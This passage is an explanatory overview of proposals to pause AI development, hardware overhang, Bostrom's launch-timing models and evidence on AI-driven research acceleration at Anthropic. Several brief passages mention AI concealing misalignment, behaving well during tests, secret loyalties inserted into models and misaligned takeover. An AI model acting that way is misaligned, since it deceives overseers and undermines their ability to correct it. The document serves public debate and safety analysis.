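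The plans also differ on who would decide when development resumes. Under Plan A, governments agree on limits, and each country regulates its own companies within them while the other countries check. Scher and colleagues would give authority to an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly, though other powerful countries could join later.

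Scher and colleagues suggest, as proof of safety, a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Under Plan A, regulators assess each system separately and require a safety case before allowing greater capability. In 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

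The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S and thinks it might be better than its own plan. Plan S is simpler, so it would be harder for inexperienced regulators to get wrong. But the group expects it to collapse into another race within a decade or so. Researchers would have learned less about alignment by then, because they would have had only weaker systems to study.

Alexander gives several reasons why no agreement can last forever. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also cites an estimate that about 1.5% of chips would escape detection, which might let a secret project gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training runs will fit on equipment that is easier to hide.

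This is a strong argument against a very long halt, but it also applies to Plan A. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance that it collapses is about 72% over 25 years and about 43% over the 11 years from Plan A's agreement to its superintelligence.

### Whether governments would agree

Semafor compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics, personal interest and greed. The people who proposed the plan don't expect it to happen either, and put the odds at 3–15%. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues' announcement of *AI 2040* (2026) doubted that politicians would see AI as a race to superintelligence. If they did, he added, they would probably nationalise the companies rather than leave such a dangerous technology in private hands.

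According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection is that superintelligence isn't coming soon. If that is right, either plan would sacrifice a great deal to prevent a danger that isn't close.

Kokotajlo replies, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that people should recommend what would be good even if their audience probably won't listen. He also sees a precedent in the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned together constantly without fully trusting each other. He thinks a leading country has more self-interest in limiting AI than it had in limiting nuclear weapons, because its own warheads are very unlikely to explode by accident, whereas its AI might well turn on it or help its president become a dictator. But the wartime allies were already fighting Germany, while governments limiting AI would have to act on a danger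 that many of them doubt. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would begin with modest steps to increase transparency and trust.

In his second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Besides worrying about authoritarian states, he expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

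Lifland said on 1 December 2026 that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. The US should resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever the consequences. Even then, it should go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

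Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against a permanent pause by democracies alone, but a much weaker one against a verified agreement that also binds China. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Lifland doesn't think anyone is a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's promise to stop gives little reassurance on this point, because Anthropic wouldn't know it had a reason to stop if a model concealed its misalignment.

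### The power needed for enforcement

Governments would need new powers over chips, data centres and researchers to enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would then control the world's most powerful technology. They suggest keeping the new powers narrow, sharing control of them among countries and making their use transparent.

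The comparison favours a halt if superintelligence is near. If it is decades away, people would live under the new controls for years before those controls prevented anything. A council led by the United States and China would also, at least at first, leave most of humanity with little say over when development resumes.

Plan A spreads oversight more widely, because anyone with the expertise could examine published research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that this would make it much harder for a company to insert secret loyalties into AI that governments and armies depend on. The essay concedes that governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to publish. Published research would also help secret projects, though they would still have to get enough chips.

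### When to resume

Neither plan includes an agreed test for ending the halt. A requirement for expert consensus may be impossible to meet when even close colleagues disagree. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo puts the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70% if the leading company slows down for only a few months, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Evidence that satisfied Greenblatt might not satisfy Kokotajlo. Governments would have to decide in advance whose agreement they needed, and would be tempted to choose experts who already shared their view.

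Even a good record would be limited evidence. Under Plan S, it would come from systems much weaker than the ones governments were deciding whether to allow. Under Plan A, it would come from systems close to superintelligence, which makes it more relevant, but those systems would also be better at behaving well during tests. In the scenario, safety cases that rely on guarding an AI start to fail during the pause at expert level. Regulators then have to judge what the AI's actual goals are, which nobody knows how to do today.

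Regulators could limit the harm from mistakes by resuming development in small steps and stopping again if something went wrong. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, recommends adjusting the pace as people learn how difficult alignment is. But this works only while people can still switch the systems off, and in Plan A, the scenario under review, they give up that ability in 2040. The review notes that Plan A seems to deliberately avoid calling this handover wise.

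Governments might also resume development before anyone has shown that it is safe. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A leader who believed a rival was a year from success would have a strong reason to resume, however little alignment researchers had achieved.

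## The view that slowing down brings its own dangers and costs

If a halt to AI development ended because one government feared a rival's secret project, it would end suddenly. Companies would restart with the chips and ideas accumulated during the halt, and AI might then improve more abruptly than if nobody had stopped. This is one reason some people who fear a hard takeoff still oppose slowing AI now. They also worry that a pause might never end, and that people would die before better medicine reached them.

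### How an overhang builds up

AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because researchers find more efficient algorithms. A ban on training stronger models doesn't automatically stop either. Factories can keep making chips, which companies buy to serve their customers, and researchers can keep improving algorithms. When the ban ends, a developer can use the extra chips and better algorithms in a single training run. The resulting model may be far more capable than the last one, with no intermediate models for people to learn from.

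Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months. Without a pause, the largest training run grows to 1.4 times its original size after three months, twice after six, 2.8 times after nine and four times after a year. Developers can build and test a model at each stage. With a one-year pause, the largest run stays the same size until the pause ends, when it can immediately quadruple.

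Better algorithms would make the jump larger. If research continued during the pause at the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues estimated, the first run afterwards would be worth 12 times the last one before it. The jump would be smaller if the pause also restricted chip production or algorithm research:

| Growth in computing power during the year | Algorithm research continues | Algorithm research at half speed | Algorithm research stops |
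|---|---|---|---|
| Continues (doubles every 6 months) | 12 times | 6.9 times | 4 times |
| At half speed (doubles once) | 6 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| Stops | 3 times | 1.7 times | No jump |

A year of normal progress would also have brought a factor of 12, so in this example the jump doesn't take AI further than it would have gone without a pause. The danger is that people reach that point without having used or studied the models in between. The real jump would probably be smaller than the largest figure, because algorithm research needs computing power for experiments, and a strict pause would limit those experiments too.

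### Whether a pause has to end in a jump

The size of the overhang depends largely on what companies are allowed to do during the pause. If they can keep serving customers, as in the temporary pause the AI Futures Project described, they have good reason to keep buying chips, which they can switch to training afterwards. Plan S would leave a much smaller overhang because it restricts both chips and algorithm research.

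Governments could also let training resume gradually. Suppose that after the one-year pause the supply of computing power is four times what the largest permitted run can use, and that the supply keeps doubling every six months. If regulators let the largest run double every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year while the supply grew fourfold. After one year the supply would be only twice what the largest run could use, and after two years the overhang would be gone. AI would improve faster than usual for those two years, but without a sudden jump.

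This works only if somebody can still enforce limits after the pause ends. The overhang argument is therefore a stronger objection to a pause that might collapse than to one with a planned end. Plan A places data centres abroad as a precaution against such a collapse.

The danger of an overhang also depends on when the pause happens. If developers paused in 2027 and caught up in 2028, and takeoff began in 2032, the overhang would be long gone and the pause would not have made the takeoff more abrupt. The same jump during a takeoff might carry AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in one training run. A pause saved for the last moment would therefore come when safety research may be most productive, as Amodei argues, but also when an overhang would do the most harm.

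### Starting sooner to get a slower takeoff

An overhang can build up even if nobody pauses. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that a new algorithm could cause a hard takeoff if the world already had much more hardware than the algorithm needed, because developers could immediately use it to its full potential. The overhang grows the longer the algorithm takes to discover. If the world's data centres could run a million copies of a human-level AI today, and their capacity doubled every two years, developers who discovered the algorithm ten years from now could start with 32 million copies.

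OpenAI's leaders used this reasoning in 2023 to defend building AI soon. Altman wrote that many of them thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. They expected an early start to make coordination easier and the hardware overhang smaller. Altman has since agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing, but the argument still bears on whether to slow down before takeoff.

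Supporters of this argument favour short timelines only because they think an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. If takeoff would be equally slow either way, a later start would be better, because people would also get the extra years before it began. Besides the hardware, supporters point out that in 2023 only a handful of companies were at the frontier, all of them Western, and most said they took the risks seriously. Their huge data centres also made them easy to identify. A later takeoff might involve more companies in more countries, some of them less cautious.

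Supporters also think a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, for both safety research and regulation, so a longer takeoff could justify giving up years of preparation.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much time people lose later. If chips and algorithms contribute equally to progress, and a six-month pause stops algorithm research but not chip production, developers will have three months of progress stored up when the pause ends. People will have gained six months with the current models and lost three months with slightly better ones. They are worse off only if a month with the better models is worth more than two months with the current ones. That could be true just before takeoff, since Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought safety research might become several times more valuable during a slow takeoff. It is much less plausible years earlier, when the two generations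 of models would be about equally useful to study.

The coordination argument has also weakened since 2023. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. If that is right, an agreement among Western companies alone would not last long. Waiting could make coordination even harder, because there are still few frontier developers and they need large data centres, and both of these could change.

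The hardware argument supports using existing chips sooner, but not making more of them. A company that pays for new chip factories brings takeoff closer and increases the hardware available when takeoff begins. The argument therefore implies that chip production should grow slowly.

A company can more easily influence when takeoff starts than how long it lasts. If AI can rapidly improve its own algorithms without much more hardware, starting early may bring an equally hard takeoff sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

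### The objections to the 2023 pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a broader case against pausing in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. She argued that alignment research depends on feedback from real systems, so a pause would weaken that research by restricting it to models no stronger than GPT-4. She also expected a pause to make a hard takeoff more likely by creating an overhang, and to push research into countries with looser rules.

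Her point about feedback is weaker today because, as Amodei argues, safety researchers have far more to study in current models than they had in those of 2023. A pause would still prevent researchers from studying the next generation of models. Gradual resumption answers part of her objection about overhang, if governments can enforce it.

### The people who would die waiting

If superintelligence would greatly improve medicine, delaying it would lead to deaths it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), so a year's delay could lead to as many as 62 million such deaths. New treatments would take time to reach patients even without a delay, but with one, patients would get each treatment a year later.

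Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die on the operating table, but without surgery the disease will kill them. He thinks a comparison to Russian roulette is misleading, because people who don't play are safe. The heart patient may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die before one is available.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes people today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average. With a chance *x* that the launch kills everyone, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk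 would be 33%.

The 97% figure applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, so it is a weaker argument against a pause than it sounds. Most people who want a pause would like to build it later, once it is safer. Bostrom's other models compare building it now with building it later.

### When to launch

In Bostrom's basic timing model, safety research reduces the risk of launching AI by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*, it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Everyone also has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, equivalent to 40 remaining years on average. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the launch risk by more than it raises people's chance of dying beforehand.

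Suppose a launch has a 50% risk of failure, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that would succeed about half the time, a loss of roughly 1.25 points. The gain is larger, so people should wait. Once the risk is down to about 19%, waiting another year gains about 2 points and loses about 2, so they should launch. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the yearly rate at which the risk falls.

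These are some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a last column calculated from the same formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
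| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

On this view, a long wait makes sense when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If it achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls, so the best choice may be to launch the AI despite a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

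Bostrom then allows the pace of safety research to change. He expects a "safety windfall" of fast progress once developers have the system they intend to launch, because researchers can test it directly and use it in their own work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year, nearly halving it overall. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

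In one scenario, the system is five years away and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year until it is built. The best pause after that is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%. If people could also choose when to build the system, the best choice at a 20% risk would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

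These short pauses partly reflect the schedule he chose. Many of the best pauses in his scenarios are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. If the windfall lasted five years, the best pause for people facing a high risk would be longer.

He also considers tests that give imperfect evidence of whether a system is safe. People can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Compared with having no tests, testing lengthened the average wait in four of his eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four.

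### How much the results depend on the assumptions

The basic model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to about 0.76% of the world's population each year, less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. The rates differ because he gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most deaths come late in life. With 0.76% in his formula and risk falling by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 6%, not 19%. Someone facing a 20% risk would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, since the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

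Some results also change a lot if people care less about the distant future. With a starting risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 14 years if all future years count equally, but 76 years if each year counts 3% less than the one before. Many other waits barely change, especially when safety research is fast.

All the timing models assume that risk falls or stays the same while people wait. That may be too optimistic for a pause in which companies keep making AI more capable in private, and too pessimistic if alignment needs a breakthrough, because research might then seem to achieve nothing for eight years and remove most of the danger in the ninth. Medical advances made without superintelligence could also reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait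 50 years, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

His most important choice is to count only the interests of people alive now. In 2003 he had shown that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* questioned the narrower view, he replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance" and that he regards it as one part of a more plausible moral view.

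Even without counting future generations, a fairly low risk can justify a pause if the pause removes enough of it. *AI pause can be the best course of action even if the baseline risk of AI ruin were “only” 5%* accepts that people would die preventable deaths during the pause. Rough arithmetic shows how the pause could still save lives overall. A 5% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 410 million expected deaths, while about 310 million people will die in the next five years at the present rate. Even if superintelligence could have prevented all 310 million of those deaths, a five-year pause that removed nearly all the risk would prevent more deaths than it allowed. On the same assumption, removing only half the risk would not be enough, because it would prevent only 205 million expected deaths.

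Commentators have made the paper's conclusion sound less cautious than it is. Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445* under a headline that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That description fits Bostrom's advice to reach advanced AI quickly, but not the pause he often recommends before launching it. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

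### Pauses that go wrong or never end

Even if a perfectly timed pause would be good, Bostrom gives more than a dozen ways that trying to bring one about could do harm. For example, if governments paused too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. If campaigners warned of a catastrophe that didn't come, people might ignore later warnings. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and he accepts that a failed campaign could do some good, such as attracting money for safety research.

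A pause might also be hard to reverse. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a November 2026 LessWrong post by a writer using the name wolajacy, argues that AI's rapid progress depends on investors' enthusiasm. A pause would probably destroy that enthusiasm and cause an "AI winter", a long period with little investment in which progress would depend on Moore's law, the gradual improvement of computer chips. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

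But a collapse in investment would prevent most of the overhang that other opponents of a pause fear. If computing power doubled only every two years, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 during a one-year pause, instead of a factor of four. A pause might cause a severe AI winter or a large, sudden jump, but probably not both. A winter also needn't be permanent. If the cost of computing power halved every two years, a training run would cost about 3% as much after ten years, and investors might well return.

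Laws could be a more lasting obstacle. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that there is a considerable chance of an AI ban with no fixed end, and notes that governments may keep some existing bans, such as those concerning human genomes, until they can no longer enforce them. Bostrom compares repeated delay to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, a little more testing would seem worthwhile. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they might always prefer to wait, even as older and sicker people died.

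Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if many developers could go ahead. He is more worried about a single international body that controls the timing everywhere, so his objection applies more strongly to Plan A or Plan S than to a pause by one company. He is fairly favourable to a leading company using its lead to pause and work on safety, because the pause would end when a competitor caught up.

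A company can also decide in advance how its pause will end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop capability research and move its researchers to alignment and products, but resume training if its pause doesn't lead others to pause too. The company would keep its staff and its income from existing models, so it would be in a much better position to restart than wolajacy's argument suggests. Governments could likewise set an expiry date for a longer pause, which only a new vote could extend. Supporters of a ban that lasts until AI is shown to be safe would object that such a pause might expire before then.

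## Would takeoff be abrupt if nobody intervened?

The value of a pause depends partly on how long takeoff would last without one. An agreement that adds a year would lengthen a ten-year takeoff by a tenth, but it would triple the length of a six-month takeoff. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually for decades may reasonably think that safety research can keep up without a slowdown, and that too many people would die waiting for better medicine if there were one. If takeoff lasts only a few months, researchers might not have time to learn from one model before the next arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt depends less on speed, because they think people get only one real test of alignment whether takeoff is fast or slow.

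People who expect a hard takeoff usually expect recursive self-improvement to cause it. They think AI will get better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### How research speeds itself up

Software efficiency is the amount of AI capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. It doubles if researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Suppose AI systems do all AI research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling software efficiency then lets those chips run twice as many of these systems, which can work on the next doubling. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling will probably need more research than the last.

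In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which of these two effects is stronger. They use a parameter called *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, the total has to quadruple before efficiency doubles once.

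Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. When *r* is 0.5, for example, the second doubling needs four times as much research as the first, and the doubled workforce takes twice as long to do it. If the first doubling takes six months, the next four take this many months:

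| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 186 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 |

Progress slows when *r* is below 1 and accelerates when it is above 1. If *r* is 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, and any number of doublings would fit into 21 months.

However, *r* doesn't determine the initial speed of progress. If automation made research so fast that the first doubling took a week, five doublings would take five weeks at an *r* of 1, and only 31 weeks even at an *r* of 0.5. A takeoff could therefore be hard even if each doubling took longer than the last.

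In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Each cycle of the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero length, and Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training a model from scratch takes months. But growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. If every generation took three months, and successive generations multiplied software efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, software would be 1,024 times as efficient after a year.

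### Shortages of chips and data

The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company's chips are already busy, a million extra AI researchers can choose experiments more carefully but can't run more of them.

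Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of experiments. Doubling only the researchers raises effort by a factor of about 1.4, and progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2. But more efficient software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many experiments each time software efficiency doubles, the threshold falls back to 1.

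Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. They conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. How well researchers can substitute for experiments is still unclear. Cunningham and colleagues call one attempt to measure this, by Whitfill and Wu, inconclusive.

Cheaper experiments might not help if researchers can only learn what they need from very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without more computing power, and AI would stagnate once companies stopped adding chips. But researchers may have found so many methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making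 their runs larger. If chips became scarce, researchers might look for different methods.

Data could also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this is less of a problem in mathematics and coding, where an AI can write many problems, keep the ones whose answers it can verify, and use them to train its successor. Optimists expect AI to learn other work almost as easily and to transform the world less than a year after it automates its own improvement. But many jobs have no quick test for a good answer, and AI may need new methods to learn them from few examples.

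Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked skills than across all skills. That acceleration might also be brief. Suppose a training process has two parts that cost $50 million each, and AI learns to do one of them for almost nothing. The total cost falls from $100 million to about $50 million and stays there until somebody makes the other part cheaper.

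Money could relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more, and companies can spend the income on chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower than the software one. Public resistance may slow them further. In the United States, companies cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

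### Whether AI progress can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Software efficiency, the number of researchers, and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an *r* of about 1.

They then needed to know how much research gains from better software. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, and estimated that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort to keep progress accelerating, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

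The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

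The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. The paper lists several estimates, and they imply quite different thresholds if research inputs triple each year:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate were right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. That estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold one covers only pretraining. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster while software improves at the same pace, *r* is lower than these figures suggest.

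Staff may also have overstated their productivity. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR cautions that such questions are hard to answer accurately. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are 2–4% per point, about a seventh to a quarter of what self-sustaining progress would need.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He thinks the feedback would have to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

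### Diminishing returns

In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith summarises Naam's argument, which starts from OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research. Naam argues that even if AI could do all the research, each gain in capability would speed it up by less than the one before, and developers would need exponentially more chips and money to keep accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but point out that each further unit of progress costs more. They also fitted an economic model to AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find.

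A hard takeoff is possible even if each improvement takes more research than the last. The value of *r* already reflects this increase. When *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles each time. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if the research needed for each doubling grows at least as fast as the workforce.

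Diminishing returns may well be strong for large groups of AI agents. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which many agents worked in parallel. Larger groups solved many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems levelled off quickly, far below what models of an intelligence explosion assume. If research depends on occasional breakthroughs that no agent can make alone, running a million copies of the same model may add little. Naam says there are still few experiments.

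The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about what automated researchers could do. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked and AI has improved very quickly. Patel expects AI to find many easy improvements by persisting and by connecting ideas from different fields. He estimates that one automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because AI works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night.

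Fifty times as much work wouldn't produce 50 times as much progress if every researcher were waiting for the same chips. Still, Patel has good reason to distrust extrapolations from today's models, because AI's effect could rise quickly after years of modest gains if it becomes much better at the parts of research that people still do. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per index point to increase. They cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But they also note that recent models still usually fail at complex debugging, even though they often beat people at well-defined optimisation problems.

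### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers examined data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

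The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It guessed that AI's help with research caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

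People still direct most of this research. Anthropic staff told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

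METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because making each person faster doesn't speed up the whole company as much. At 15% per index point, research effort doubles after five points. But if research as a whole did speed up as much as staff believed, and the new model scored fewer than five points above Mythos 5, the feedback would have been strong enough to sustain itself over that period.

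The amount of code that Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes longer programs than people would have written for the same task, the increase in code overstates the increase in useful output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his calculation.

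Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

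METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

### Why other measurements show less acceleration

Anthropic's own published estimates were lower. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The estimates don't necessarily conflict, since 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval.

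METR was more critical of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It had also seen a private version, and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands.

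A single improvement can also look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and rises by 19 in the latest year. The pace may have nearly doubled, or one unusually good model may have added nine points on top of normal progress. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos, but he thinks the internal models' scores rule this out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, so the evidence is recent, but three models from one company can't show how long the faster pace will last.

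The two indexes may also measure different skills. As of August 2026, Epoch had found no recent acceleration in AI as a whole. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. He guesses that Anthropic's index includes more coding and multi-step agent tasks, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. He considers Anthropic's index better for spotting signs of feedback, because AI research relies heavily on coding. Anthropic's index may be a worse guide to how quickly AI is changing the rest of the economy.

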